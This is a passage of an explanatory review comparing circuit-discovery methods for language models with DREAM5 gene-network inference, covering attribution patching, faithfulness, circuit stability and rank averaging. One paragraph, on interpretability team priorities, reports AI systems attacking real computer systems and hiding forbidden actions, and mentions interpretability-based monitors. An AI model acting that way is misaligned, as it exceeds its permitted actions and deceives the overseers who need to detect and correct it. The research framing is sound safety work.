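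On the task with Mary and John, head 11 in layer 4 of GPT-2 small ranks 7th among all heads by exact patching but only 27th by attribution patching, which underestimates its effect by a factor of 4.4. This head helps detect the repeated name, so a researcher who kept only the top 20 heads by attribution patching would miss part of the mechanism. Computing the quadratic term takes one more backward pass and moves the head up to 12th. The average error on the five most important heads fell from 18% to 3% when the correction was split into five steps. When the patch is large, the correction can make the estimate worse. On the same task in another model, Pythia-410M, a single step increased the error from 22% to 47%, and five steps brought it down to 18%.

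### From a list of scores to a circuit

Researchers build a circuit by selecting edges from a ranked list. They usually rank edges by the size of the score and ignore its sign, because an edge that works against the right answer is also part of the mechanism. The simplest rule is to keep the top n edges, but a head may then have an outgoing edge in the circuit and no incoming one, so it passes on only counterfactual information. Hanna and colleagues instead use a greedy search, which they found produces more faithful circuits, and then delete any node left without inputs or without outputs. On a grammar task, this step deleted EAP's circuits of 100 and 200 edges completely, because EAP had given too low a score to the edge from the input to the first MLP, which the model needs for almost everything.

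To test a circuit, the researcher runs the model on clean prompts while every edge outside the circuit carries its counterfactual value. If m is the resulting score, b the full model's score on the clean prompts and b′ its score on the counterfactual ones, then

faithfulness = (m − b′) / (b − b′)

A faithfulness of 1 means the circuit does as well as the full model, and 0 means it does no better than the model on the counterfactual prompts. Hanna and colleagues looked for circuits with 1–2% of the edges, or about 325 to 650 in GPT-2 small, and a faithfulness of at least 0.85. On the task with Mary and John, circuits from exact patching soon passed 0.8, while those from EAP and EAP-IG levelled off at 0.6. This gap appeared when the scores came from the logit difference but not when they came from the KL divergence.

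The circuit that Wang and colleagues found by hand reached 87% of the full model's logit difference, but on an easier test. They replaced whole heads outside the circuit with average values, kept all the connections among the heads inside it and left every MLP running. Makou and colleagues found that a looser test, which kept every outgoing edge of any component in the circuit instead of only the selected edges, raised apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points.

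### The methods in use in 2026

Gradient methods have largely replaced exact patching for the first pass over a model. Makou and colleagues report that the version of EAP-IG that blends the inputs has the best average performance on MIB, a benchmark for circuit-finding methods, but they used ACDC on models of up to 1.4 billion parameters. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) applies EAP-IG to models of up to four billion parameters and picks the smallest circuit whose faithfulness reaches 85%.

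The method also works on larger models, at least by this measure. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) reports that EAP-IG circuits of relative size 0.05 for the task with Mary and John have a faithfulness of 0.63 in GPT-2, 0.94 in a Qwen model with seven billion parameters and 1.06 in a Llama model with eight billion. A value above 1 means the circuit favours the right name more strongly than the full model does. This can happen when the circuit leaves out components that work against the answer, so a value above 1 does not indicate a better circuit.

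Several newer methods change one part of the procedure. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) describes relevance patching, which keeps the activation difference but replaces the gradient with a signal that preserves the total attribution from one layer to the next. The method needs only one backward pass. Guided-AP, from October 2026, makes a few exact measurements, uses them to learn how attribution patching tends to err, and then corrects the remaining scores. Edge-masking methods use gradient descent to learn which edges to keep. *MechRL* (2026) trains a single policy to prune GPT-2 small's graph for twelve behaviours, and the policy also works on a behaviour absent from its training.

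All methods that compare two prompts depend on a good counterfactual. A counterfactual is easy to write for a template with two names, but *Beyond Patching* points out that this is much harder for natural text or for behaviour with several steps. Its own method, gradient spectral analysis, is meant to work without one.

### Learned features as nodes

So far the nodes have been heads and MLP layers. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic introduced attribution graphs, which use different nodes. To build one, the researchers first train a second network, a cross-layer transcoder, to reproduce the outputs of the model's MLP layers from a large set of features. Only a few features are active at a time, and many respond to something a person can name, such as a particular city or the last digit of a sum.

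An attribution graph describes the model's response to one prompt. Its nodes are the features active at each position, the tokens of the prompt, the likely next tokens, and error nodes that represent whatever the transcoder failed to reproduce. To compute the edges, the researchers hold the attention patterns and the scaling of the residual stream at their values for that prompt. The input to each feature is then a sum of contributions from earlier nodes, and each contribution is the weight of one edge. These weights measure direct effects and are exact within the simplified model. The researchers then prune the graph and check its main paths by changing features in the original model.

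An attribution graph in its original form holds the attention patterns fixed, so it doesn't explain how they arose. Much of the circuit for the task with Mary and John consists of heads that steer other heads' attention away from "John". The graph would show that information about "Mary" reached the output, but not why the name movers attended to "Mary". Its nodes also depend on how the transcoder was trained, so two transcoders can give different graphs of the same computation.

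Learned features may be less necessary than researchers thought. The blog post *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) summarises work by the interpretability company Goodfire, which argues that single neurons are already fairly easy to interpret. Removing the weakest 92% of neuron activations raised the loss of the model Goodfire studied by only 2.9%. If this holds for other models, neurons could serve as a circuit's nodes without a second network to define them.

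### Away from complete accounts

Two of the field's leading teams have given up complete explanation as their main goal. One of them, Google DeepMind's interpretability team, announced in December 2025 that it had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems that bear more directly on safety. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) explains the change. Its co-authors include Arthur Conmy, who had worked on both ACDC and edge attribution patching.

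Anthropic's team followed a year later. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team had mainly tried to understand models fully, by splitting them into interpretable components and describing how these interact. This has proved difficult, and the team now prioritises work that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so people who read only the output may miss a problem. Another is that AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to hide forbidden actions, and investigators need to know why. The team has had more success with tools that translate a model's internal activity into text. Anthropic already uses monitors that draw on such tools, although Lindsey does not consider them reliable enough to be the main safeguard.

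## Why did no single gene-network method win everywhere?

Circuit researchers now have a growing list of methods to choose from. Biologists were in the same position by 2010. The rate at which they published new methods for inferring gene networks was doubling every two years, according to *Revealing strengths and weaknesses of methods for gene network inference* (Marbach, Prill and colleagues, 2010). The DREAM3 and DREAM4 contests had compared such methods on simulated networks of at most 100 genes. DREAM5, the 2010 round, added real measurements from whole organisms. *Wisdom of crowds for robust gene network inference* (Marbach, Costello and colleagues, 2012) reports the DREAM5 results.

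### The DREAM5 experiment

The organisers collected existing data for two bacteria, *E. coli* and *Staphylococcus aureus*, and for the yeast *Saccharomyces cerevisiae*. The data came from microarrays, each of which measures the RNA of thousands of genes in one sample. Some samples came from cells exposed to a drug or a new environment, and others from time courses. Very few came from cells in which someone had directly deleted or overexpressed a transcription factor:

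| | Possible regulators | Genes | Arrays | Arrays with a transcription factor directly perturbed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *E. coli* | 296 | 4,297 | 806 | 67 |
| Yeast | 183 | 5,667 | 537 | 3 |
| *S. aureus* | 90 | 2,677 | 161 | 0 |

The organisers simulated a fourth dataset from the known *E. coli* network with 10% random edges added. They used the same simulator as in the earlier contests and generated about as many arrays as they had for the real bacterium.

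Twenty-nine teams took part, and the organisers ran six common methods, including CLR and ARACNE, for a total of 35 methods. The organisers replaced the gene names with codes and did not reveal the organisms, so that no team could look up known edges. Each team received a list of possible transcription factors and a description of each array, including which gene was deleted, if any. Each team then returned a ranked list of up to 100,000 edges.

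To score the lists, the organisers needed a gold standard for each network. For the simulation, they had the true network. For *E. coli*, they used 2,066 edges with strong experimental evidence in RegulonDB, a curated database. For yeast, they used only edges with strong evidence both that the transcription factor binds near the gene and that evolution has conserved the binding site. They couldn't score *S. aureus* because too few of its edges were known. They ignored predictions about genes with no known edges, but counted any other predicted edge outside the gold standard as false. A method could therefore lose points for finding a real edge that biologists had not yet confirmed.

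As in the earlier rounds, the organisers turned each network's AUPR and AUROC into a score. The overall score is the mean over the three scored networks.

### A different winner on each network

GENIE3, the random forest method that had won part of DREAM4, came first overall. ANOVerence came second. It uses analysis of variance to measure how strongly a target depends on a transcription factor, and gives extra weight to the arrays with direct perturbations. TIGRESS, a sparse regression method, came third. Its developers, Haury, Mordelet and colleagues (2012), in *TIGRESS*, list the results of these three and of the two best-known older methods:

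| | Simulation: AUPR (score) | *E. coli*: AUPR (score) | Yeast: AUPR (score) | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GENIE3 | 0.291 (104.7) | 0.093 (14.8) | 0.021 (1.4) | 40.3 |
| ANOVerence | 0.245 (54.0) | 0.119 (45.9) | 0.022 (2.2) | 34.0 |
| TIGRESS | 0.301 (87.8) | 0.069 (4.4) | 0.020 (1.1) | 31.1 |
| CLR | 0.255 (55.0) | 0.075 (5.3) | 0.021 (1.1) | 20.5 |
| ARACNE | 0.187 (24.5) | 0.069 (3.2) | 0.018 (0.0) | 9.2 |

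TIGRESS had the best AUPR on the simulation, and ANOVerence had the best on *E. coli*. The two best methods on yeast are not in this table, and each combines several kinds of analysis. GENIE3 won overall because of the simulation, which supplied 87% of its points. ANOVerence beat it on both *E. coli* and yeast.

The choice of measure also mattered. On the simulation, TIGRESS had a higher AUPR than GENIE3 but a lower AUROC (0.782 against 0.815). Haury and colleagues found a similar pattern after tuning TIGRESS and concluded that its top-ranked predictions were more reliable but that it made more errors further down the list.

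A method's family was a poor predictor of its score. The eight regression methods ranged from third best to fourth worst, and several used the same equation but resampled the data differently. Marbach, Prill and colleagues had found the same in DREAM3, where the top five included methods based on correlation, mutual information, Bayesian networks and dynamical models. Other teams used the same four approaches and did no better than chance.

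A method's family did predict which edges it would favour. Marbach and colleagues compared the methods' ranked lists of edges using principal component analysis, which finds the main ways the lists differ. The first component mostly reflected accuracy, while the second and third separated the methods into clusters that matched the main families. Two regression methods could therefore differ widely in accuracy and still favour the same kinds of edges. Because the families made different kinds of errors, averaging all the teams' rankings produced a network with a better overall score than any single method's.

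Tuning on one network did not help on the others. After the contest, Haury and colleagues adjusted the settings of TIGRESS on the simulated data, which raised its score there from 87.8 to 105.3. The same settings lowered its score from 4.4 to 3.3 on *E. coli* and from 1.1 to 0.5 on yeast. One setting is the number of steps in which the method adds regulators for each gene. Two steps worked best on the simulation, but 100 worked much better on the two organisms. The researchers could discover this only because they had the gold standards by then.

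Later methods show the same pattern. *KBoost* compares six methods, the latest from 2020. On the simulation, two newer methods, KBoost and ENNET, reach AUPRs of 0.43 and 0.44, compared with 0.29 for GENIE3. On *E. coli*, they reach only 0.04 and 0.05, compared with 0.09 for GENIE3. All six methods have an AUPR of 0.02 on yeast.

### Why yeast was so hard

On yeast, the five methods in the table had AUROCs between 0.50 and 0.52, close to chance. Marbach and colleagues attribute this to nearly all the methods assuming that a transcription factor's RNA level rises and falls with the RNA levels of its targets. They found that this held in *E. coli* but not in yeast.

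The assumption can fail because the protein regulates the target, but the arrays measure only RNA. Suppose a cell makes a steady amount of RNA from gene A, and a signal from outside the cell switches on A's protein, which is already there. Gene B then responds although A's RNA has not changed, so no method can find the link from the two genes' RNA levels alone. This kind of control, which acts after the RNA is made, is more common in eukaryotes (organisms whose cells have a nucleus, such as yeast and humans) than in bacteria. Marbach and colleagues suggest adding other data, such as where transcription factors bind to DNA. They also note that the yeast gold standard is less complete than the *E. coli* one, which may account for some of the low scores.

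A knockout avoids the problem because a cell without the gene cannot make the protein. But only three yeast arrays had a directly perturbed transcription factor.

The assumption is not very secure in *E. coli* either. In *E. coli gene regulatory networks are inconsistent with gene expression data*, Larsen, Röttger and colleagues (2018) used the DREAM5 arrays to compute the correlation between each transcription factor and its known targets. The correlation averaged 0.12, compared with 0.02 for all possible pairs. Repressors should correlate negatively with their targets, but their average was +0.10, almost the same as the +0.14 for activators. In the simulated data, repressors averaged −0.23 and activators +0.21.

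Larsen and colleagues also counted how often a target failed to respond as expected from its known regulators. When they rewired the *E. coli* network at random, the number of failures rose by only 1.6%, compared with 52% for the same rewiring in the simulation.

This helps to explain why success on the simulation predicted success on real cells so poorly. The simulator's equations make each gene's protein in proportion to its RNA, so a transcription factor's RNA is always a good guide to its activity. Methods that relied most heavily on this assumption could lose the most accuracy on real cells.

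### Cascades against feed-forward loops

Marbach and colleagues tested which kinds of edges each method favoured by taking small patterns from the gold standards and comparing the average rank of the edges in each pattern with that of edges outside it. Regression and Bayesian network methods did better on cascades (A→B→C), while correlation and mutual information did better on feed-forward loops.

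For example, suppose A varies between samples with a variance of 1, and B = 2A plus independent noise that also has a variance of 1. In the cascade, C = 3B, and in the feed-forward loop, C = 3B + A.

A method based on correlation scores A and C alone. Their correlation is 0.89 in the cascade and 0.92 in the loop, so the method will rank A→C highly in both, which is right for the loop and wrong for the cascade. Mutual information gives the same result because it also scores one pair at a time.

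Regression considers A and B together. In the cascade, B predicts C perfectly, so the method correctly leaves A out. In the loop, A also affects C directly, but B already contains most of the information about A, and B alone accounts for 99.7% of the variance in C. Adding A would improve the fit by the remaining 0.3%. The penalty that keeps the number of regulators small will usually outweigh that gain, and the method then drops the real edge from A to C.

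The penalty in sparse regression therefore suits networks that contain more cascades than loops. Relaxing it would recover some of the missing edges but also admit more false ones. The sparse methods also tended to miss edges where several regulators share a target or one regulator has several targets.

Regression does not remove all indirect edges. On another *E. coli* dataset, Haury and colleagues found that TIGRESS's false predictions mostly joined genes two steps apart in the known network, usually two targets of the same regulator. Some of these edges may be real but unconfirmed. In other cases, the two targets may be expressed more like each other than like their regulator.

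DREAM3 had also shown that a gene's regulators are harder to identify when it has many of them, because when one regulator changes, the others can mask the effect. At the median, the method that came fourth on the 100-gene networks ranked the edge to a gene with a single regulator above 97% of its list. For genes with nine regulators, the median fell to 46%, which is no better than chance. Only the winner, the knockout method of Yip and colleagues, performed well on genes with many regulators.

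### What direct knockouts added

Several DREAM5 teams explicitly used the arrays from experiments that deleted or overexpressed a transcription factor. Marbach and colleagues found that these teams recovered the targets of the perturbed factors much more reliably than other teams, and were better at telling which of two transcription factors regulates the other. Other kinds of experiment were also informative, but less so.

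The drawback was more false edges in cascades, the usual weakness of knockout methods. Schaffter and colleagues tested three knockout methods, including the z-score, on simulated data from networks cut out of the *E. coli* and yeast maps. All three did significantly worse on the yeast networks, which contain more cascades, and their scores fell as the number of cascades in a network rose. Knockout methods would therefore have looked better in a contest that used only *E. coli* networks than in one that used only yeast networks.

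*Knowledge of the perturbation design is essential for accurate gene regulatory network inference* (Seçilmiş, Hillerton and colleagues, 2022) later tested methods on the part of the DREAM5 *E. coli* data in which the perturbed gene was known. Methods that used this knowledge had an AUPR between 0.30 and 0.38, while methods that ignored it scored between 0.01 and 0.03. GENIE3, which ignored it, scored 0.03, compared with about 0.10 on the full dataset. In simulations, the methods that used this knowledge dropped to chance when the researchers scrambled the record of which gene had been perturbed.

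The size of the gap is uncertain. In the simulations, Seçilmiş and colleagues also gave the first group credit for finding each gene's effect on itself, which is easy to see when that gene is the one perturbed. With noisy data, these self-effects accounted for much of the group's accuracy. If they scored the *E. coli* data the same way, the figures of 0.30 to 0.38 are too high.

### Circuit methods tested on one or two tasks

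The DREAM papers do not discuss neural networks, so any lesson for circuit discovery is an inference. The most direct lesson is that a method's rank on the task with Mary and John may depend more on that circuit than on the method. ACDC can discard one of two heads that do the same job, and attribution patching underestimates the importance of a component whose effect has levelled off. The damage from each error should depend on how many duplicate heads or saturated components a circuit contains, just as the damage from cascade errors depends on the number of cascades in a gene network. The ranking of two methods could therefore reverse from one task to the next.

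Results can also depend on the model. The quadratic correction to attribution patching helped in GPT-2 small but could make results worse in Pythia-410M.

The experience with TIGRESS suggests that researchers should fix a method's settings, including its threshold, before trying it on new tasks. Ideally, someone other than its designers would choose those tasks. Prill and colleagues gave a similar reason for holding blind contests, warning that designers can be "lulled into a false sense of security" by their own benchmarks.

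The yeast failure is less likely to recur in this form in neural networks. Biologists measured RNA even though proteins were regulating the genes, but interpretability researchers can read the activations that later components receive. They can also test a method on twenty tasks without growing new cultures, so they have less reason than biologists to stop at two.

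## Do circuit-discovery methods agree with each other, or with themselves?

Researchers can easily repeat a circuit analysis to check whether it finds the same circuit, and often it does not. The circuit found for one behaviour in one model can change when researchers draw new prompts, reword the prompts or alter a setting of the method. The DREAM5 organisers could score conflicting gene networks against known edges, but circuit researchers have no list of known edges for a trained language model, so they have to work out what the disagreement means.

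### From varying scores to different graphs

The instability starts with the edge scores. Méloux and colleagues calculated exact patching scores for GPT-2 small on the tasks with Mary and John and with years ("The war lasted from 1517 to 15"). An edge's exact score typically varied from prompt to prompt by about half its mean. EAP's estimates were generally smaller and less spread out than the exact scores, but their spread was larger relative to their mean, and often exceeded it.

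Averaging over more prompts makes scores more reliable, but two edges with similar scores can still swap ranks. Suppose edges P and Q have true average scores of 0.30 and 0.29, and the circuit has room for only one of them. If the standard deviation of each edge's score across prompts is half its mean, an average over 100 prompts is typically off by about 0.015, more than the 0.01 gap between the edges. Q then scores higher than P in about 32% of datasets, provided the two scores vary independently. If the standard deviation equals the mean, this happens in about 40% of datasets. With 10,000 prompts and the smaller standard deviation, it would almost never happen.

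The averages in this example change by only a few hundredths, but that can be enough to move an edge into or out of the circuit. If two circuits have n edges each and differ in k of them, their Jaccard index is (n − k)/(n + k), so swapping 10 edges out of 100 gives 0.82 and swapping 28 gives 0.56. Later steps can enlarge the difference, because pruning a head removes all of its edges and each edge ACDC deletes affects its later tests.

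### The same method on new prompts

Méloux and colleagues measured how much this matters for whole circuits. They ran EAP-IG on 100 bootstrap datasets, each drawn with replacement from the original prompts, and compared every pair of circuits. They did the same with freshly generated datasets and with paraphrased prompts. The table shows the average Jaccard index. In the third task, verb agreement, the model must choose the verb form that matches a singular or plural noun.

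| | Bootstrap | New datasets | Paraphrased prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mary and John, GPT-2 small | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| Mary and John, Llama-3.2-1B | 0.39 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| Mary and John, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.34 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Years, Llama-3.2-1B | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| Years, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.85 |
| Verb agreement, GPT-2 small | 1.00 | 1.00 | not tested |
| Verb agreement, Llama-3.2-1B | 0.66 | 0.80 | not tested |
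| Verb agreement, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.69 | 0.77 | not tested |
| Average | 0.561 | 0.790 | 0.799 |

The averages understate the gap between bootstrapping and paraphrasing because the paraphrasing column has no figure for verb agreement. Across the five rows with all three figures, the bootstrap average is only 0.43.

Oddly, resampling the old prompts changes the circuit more than writing new ones. Méloux and colleagues suggest that the general mechanism is fairly robust to rewording, while the exact edges depend on which prompts are in the sample. But the bootstrap circuits also matched the full model less well. For Llama-3.2-1B on the task with Mary and John, they gave a different answer from the full model on 66% of prompts, compared with 15% for circuits from new datasets. The two experiments may therefore have differed in more than how the prompts were drawn.

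Méloux and colleagues tentatively propose calling a circuit stable only if its average Jaccard index is above 0.8 over at least 100 bootstrap datasets. Of the eight cases in the table, only GPT-2 small on verb agreement passes. Passing doesn't show that a circuit is correct, since a method that always returned the same wrong edges would score 1.

### The same prompts with new settings

Changing the settings can reduce the overlap even further. Méloux and colleagues compared seven versions of the procedure on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. On the task with years, EAP-IG gave a circuit of 28 edges when they summed the scores over prompts and used average activations as replacement values, and one of 10 edges when they took the median score and used counterfactual values. The two circuits shared three edges (a Jaccard index of 0.086), though each disagreed with the full model on about 20% of prompts.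 On the task with Mary and John, one pair of circuits had an overlap of 0.071. However, all seven circuits on that task had at most 12 edges and disagreed with the model on at least 69% of prompts, so none of them explained the behaviour well.

The choice of edges is far from random, though. Méloux and colleagues obtained 330 circuits for GPT-2 small on the task with years by varying several settings and the data at once. All the circuits' edges came from the same 464, or 1.4% of the model's edges. The most common edge, from the second-to-last MLP layer to the output, appeared in 92% of the circuits.

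Different algorithms also disagree. On a copying task in five Pythia models, Makou and colleagues found a Jaccard index between 0.28 and 0.60 for ACDC and EAP-IG circuits of the same size. But in the four larger models, the ACDC circuits answered 88–96% of prompts correctly and the EAP-IG circuits only 2–15%. The low overlap in those models therefore reflects EAP-IG's failure at that circuit size more than a conflict between two good explanations.

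The largest test of settings so far, *Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026), was motivated by the EU's AI Act, which requires providers of high-risk AI systems to document how those systems work. Mahale argues that a circuit is useful evidence for this only if a second analyst, using the same tool on the same system, would reach a compatible conclusion. To test this on GPT-2 small and the task with Mary and John, Mahale varied seven choices: the scoring method, the type of ablation, the counterfactual prompts, the metric, the size threshold, the wording and the random sample of prompts. Every option came from published work. Of the 15,840 combinations, 7,561 produced a circuit that met the threshold rule. Almost every combination with one metric succeeded, but only 22% did with another.

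The median overlap between two circuits was 4%, and much of the reason it was so low is that the circuits varied in size, from 10 to 10,000 edges. A circuit of 10 edges and one of 10,000 can overlap by at most 0.1%, even if the larger contains the smaller. Based on the sizes Mahale lists, about 47% of all pairs could not have exceeded 4% because of their sizes alone.

Mahale also wrote a fixed program that turns each circuit into the kind of claim a provider might file. The claim states whether the behaviour lies mainly in early, middle or late layers, and whether the circuit is sparse, moderate or distributed. Two randomly chosen combinations led to different claims 73.2% of the time. The most common claims were a distributed circuit in the early layers (41%) and a sparse circuit in the late layers (28%). Agreeing on a metric in advance lowered the disagreement rate to 59.4%, more than agreeing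 on any other single choice did.

When Mahale removed size from the claim and compared only circuits with equal numbers of edges, the rate fell to 27.1%. That average combines very different cases. With the original claims, circuits of 5,000 or 10,000 edges always agreed with others of the same size, while smaller circuits, which include most published ones, disagreed 34–58% of the time.

The circuits still contained information. They disagreed 27.5% of the time, compared with 42.3% for random sets of edges of the same size, using the original claims. This advantage came from circuits of up to 200 edges. Larger random sets include nearly every component, so they almost always lead to the same claim.

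Mahale's results cover one model and one task. A replication on Pythia-160M was planned but had not begun by August 2026. The claims are also coarse, so two circuits with no edges in common can both lie in the late layers, and two similar circuits near a boundary can fall into different categories.

These disagreements could have at least three causes. The dataset may be too small, the model may use different mechanisms for different prompts, or different settings may measure different things. Collecting more prompts fixes only the first.

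### Too little data

If sampling noise is the cause, two circuits should become more alike as the datasets grow. This makes it risky to compare stability across models when their circuits were found with different amounts of data. Makou and colleagues found that the overlap between repeated ACDC runs fell from 0.795 in the smallest model to 0.385 in the largest. But because of memory limits, ACDC used 256 prompts for the smallest model and only 64 for the largest. The largest model may have more alternative routes, as Makou and colleagues suggest, or its circuits may be noisier because ACDC used fewer prompts.

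A better scoring method can reduce the noise without more prompts. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, propose one called CEAP. EAP-IG multiplies the total change in a component's output by an average gradient, whereas CEAP multiplies the gradient at each step by the change during that step:

score = Σₖ (gradient at step k) × (aₖ₊₁ − aₖ)

where aₖ is the component's output at step k. In the earlier example, a went from 0 to 3, but the logit difference rose one-for-one with it only until a reached 1. If a stays below 1 for the first 80% of the way, the average gradient is 0.8. With many small steps, EAP-IG then estimates the effect as 0.8 × 3 = 2.4. CEAP counts only the changes that occur while the gradient is 1, so it arrives at the true effect of 1.

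Wu and colleagues drew four samples of 1,000 prompts from a pool of about 10,000 and compared the resulting circuits, using four models and three tasks. CEAP's circuits overlapped at least as much as EAP-IG's and were about equally faithful. This shows that some of the instability comes from the scoring method, though CEAP did not eliminate the instability.

Another approach is to leave out the edges that depend on the sample. Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, rerun a discovery method on 1,000 random subsets of the data. In their standard setting for image classifiers, each subset omits every example with a probability of 60%. A component enters the circuit only if more than 95% of the runs select it. They prove that, with 99.9% confidence, these decisions would stay the same after up to r changes to the dataset, where a change adds, removes or replaces one example:

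r = log(1.5 − τ) / log p, rounded down

Here τ is the required share of votes and p is the probability of omitting an example. With τ = 0.95 and p = 0.6, r is 1, so the guarantee covers a single changed example. To cover five at the same τ, p would have to be about 0.89, and each run would use only 11% of the data, which is practical only for large datasets. Because the method can reuse stored results, all the runs together take about 2.4 times as long as a single run.

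Most of the experiments used image classifiers, with a separate circuit for each class of object. On one set of unusually difficult images, certified circuits were 94% accurate, ordinary circuits 60% and the full model 7%. These figures are weak evidence that the circuits explain the model, because Anani and colleagues tested each circuit only on images of its own class. A circuit for crocodiles that always output "crocodile" would have scored 100%. Their results on GPT-2 small are easier to interpret. On the tasks with names and years, the certified circuits and EAP-IG's circuits both had perfect accuracy, but the certified circuits had 38–75% fewer edges.

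The guarantee covers changes to the examples but not to the metric, the type of ablation or the discovery method. In Mahale's experiment, fixing the random sample of prompts lowered the disagreement rate by only 0.1 percentage points, so such a guarantee would have removed very little of the disagreement.

### Different mechanisms for different prompts

An average score can mislead if the model handles some prompts differently from others. Suppose an edge scores 0.6 on half the prompts and zero on the rest. Its average and standard deviation are both 0.3, although none of the variation is random. Adding more prompts would make the average more precise, but it still wouldn't describe either half.

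Wu and colleagues found evidence of this by extracting a separate circuit for each of 1,000 prompts. For GPT-2 small on verb agreement, the prompts fell into two groups according to their template, the sentence pattern that generated them. Circuits within a group overlapped substantially, while circuits from different groups had almost no edges in common. Méloux and colleagues, using very simple prompts, found a perfect bootstrap score of 1.00 for the same model and task. So a circuit that is stable for one kind of sentence may be the wrong circuit for another.

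*Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern on the task with Mary and John, using a different method. The algorithm identifies which earlier components made each head attend where it did, using a single run and no counterfactual prompt. In GPT-2 small, the circuits formed two groups, depending on whether the right name came first or second in the opening pair. The 15 wordings tested made no clear difference. In Pythia-160M, the circuits grouped by wording instead.

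Head 9 in layer 9 of GPT-2 small, a name mover, appears in both groups but receives different information in each. In "Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", four earlier heads mark "Kelly" as the second item of a pair, and the name mover responds to that mark. When the right name comes first, the head relies on more general cues about sentence structure. A language model wrote these descriptions of the signals, and Franco and colleagues treat them as suggestive. Still, the example shows that comparing components can overstate agreement, because the same head can take part in two different mechanisms.

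Wu and colleagues conclude that a complete circuit for a task may be unattainable, since people can phrase a task in countless ways. They also tested models trained to have few nonzero connections, hoping they would use one circuit for every phrasing. The overlap between templates rose, but so did the overlap between unrelated tasks, so the models may only have been reusing the same components for more purposes. Their conclusion about complete circuits may be too pessimistic for some tasks, since GPT-2 small's circuits for names formed just two groups across all the wordings, and a researcher could describe both. But someone who uses a circuit to control a model's behaviour should test it on phrasings that weren't used to find it.

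### Different questions

Some settings change what the analysis measures. Replacing an edge's value with one from another prompt tests whether the difference between the two prompts matters, while replacing it with zero tests whether the model needs any signal there. Méloux and colleagues made counterfactuals by adding random noise to the model's input and found that the circuit changed with the amount of noise, which can happen because an edge that matters for a large disturbance may not matter for a small one.

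The metric can have the same effect. Suppose two heads each supply the right name, and either is enough. A circuit that works by itself needs only one of them, but a set of edges whose removal destroys the behaviour has to include edges from both. Two analysts with these different aims can report different circuits without either making a mistake, and no amount of data would make their circuits agree.

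Some of the disagreement behind Mahale's figure of 73.2% therefore comes from analysts asking different questions, which is not a fault in the tool. But their claims don't state which question they asked. In these experiments, a claim such as "this behaviour lies in the early layers" often depended on the metric, even though it reads as a fact about the model. Naming the metric, the ablation and the prompts would make a claim narrower and easier for a second analyst to check. It would not guarantee agreement, because analysts who used the same metric still disagreed 59.4% of the time.

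### Do different edges mean different computations?

Makou and colleagues argue that much of the disagreement is harmless, because circuits with different edges can do the same thing. In their copying task, the model reads a sequence of unrelated words in which five words occur twice, and has to repeat the word that followed them the first time. They varied only how common the words are, using four frequency bands and a mixed control. They ran ACDC three times per condition in each of five Pythia models, which produced 75 circuits.

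Functional tests suggest that the models handle rare and common words similarly, although circuits from different frequency bands overlapped slightly less than circuits from the same band, by 0.013 to 0.032. Edges found for only one band improved accuracy on the other bands by 81–97% as much as on that band. In every model except the smallest, the edges common to at least three of the five conditions recovered at least 99% of the full circuits' accuracy. Makou and colleagues call the apparent difference between bands "phantom specialization".

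Thresholding may explain this variation. When Makou and colleagues ranked the edges with EAP-IG, 59–84% of the edges specific to one band fell below the cutoff for a circuit of that size, while the edges common to all conditions ranked well above it. ACDC therefore seems to find the important edges repeatedly and fill the remaining places with borderline ones that vary from run to run.

These tests can detect real differences. Makou and colleagues trained small transformers to copy a word from the prompt after one cue and to recall a memorised answer after another. They first checked that the two rules depended on different components. The Jaccard index was 0.789 between circuits for the same rule and 0.211 between circuits for different rules, and the edges specific to one rule did not help with the other.

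However, the circuits were only partly interchangeable. In the largest Pythia model, circuits from the two rarer bands were 92% accurate on common words, but circuits from the two more common bands were only 72% accurate on rarer words. Makou and colleagues attribute the difference to the larger size of the circuits for rarer words.

Mahale disputes that interchangeable circuits explain the disagreement on the task with Mary and John, because such circuits should succeed and fail on the same prompts. Pairs of Mahale's circuits were both right or both wrong on about 60% of prompts, but nearly all of this agreement would be expected by chance. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.015.

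The two experiments are not directly comparable. Makou and colleagues kept the settings fixed and worked mostly with circuits that performed the task well. Mahale varied the settings and included circuits that were right on only 51% of prompts. Two circuits that are barely better than chance will fail on different prompts. But weak circuits cannot fully explain the low agreement, because kappa stayed below 0.05 even at sizes where accuracy reached 95%.

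Makou and colleagues also compared answers prompt by prompt and found 78–93% agreement in the four larger models. Their circuits were 88–96% accurate, and two circuits with the same accuracy in that range would agree on 79–92% of prompts even if their errors were unrelated. The agreement figure is therefore no evidence that the circuits fail on the same prompts, and the results conflict less with Mahale's 60% than they first appear to. The transfer tests do show that circuits with different edges can perform a task about equally well. Calculating kappa for Makou and colleagues' circuits would show whether they also make the same mistakes.

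## Does combining many methods give a better network?

When methods disagree about a network, a researcher who doesn't know which to trust can combine their predictions. The DREAM5 organisers did this and got a better overall score than any single team. Circuit researchers have since tried similar combinations, with less clear results. In both fields, the benefit depends on whether the methods make different mistakes.

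### Averaging the ranks

A z-score and a mutual information value are on different scales, so averaging them directly would make little sense. Averaging ranks avoids this problem. Suppose the real network is the cascade A→B→C, and a fourth gene, D, regulates nothing. Three methods rank four possible edges, with 1 for the edge each is most confident about:

| | Correlation | Regression | Knockouts | Average rank |
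|---|---|---|---|---|
| B→C (real) | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1.67 |
| A→B (real) | 1 | 3 | 3 | 2.33 |
| A→C (false) | 2 | 4 | 2 | 2.67 |
| D→C (false) | 4 | 2 | 4 | 3.33 |

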